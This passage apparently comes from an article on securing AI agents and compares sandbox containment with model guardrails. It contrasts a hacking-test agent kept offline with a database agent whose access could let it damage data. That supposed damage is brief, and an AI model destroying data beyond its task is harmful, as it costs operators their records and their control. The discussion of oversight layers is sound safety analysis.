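The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, since McKerchar also values model guardrails as an extra layer of defence. How much an operator can rely on each layer depends on the agent's job. An agent taking a hacking test rarely needs the internet, so the operator can rely mostly on containment. An agent that maintains a live database needs access that also lets it damage the data, so the operator has to rely on recoverable deletion, separate backups and the agent's own restraint.
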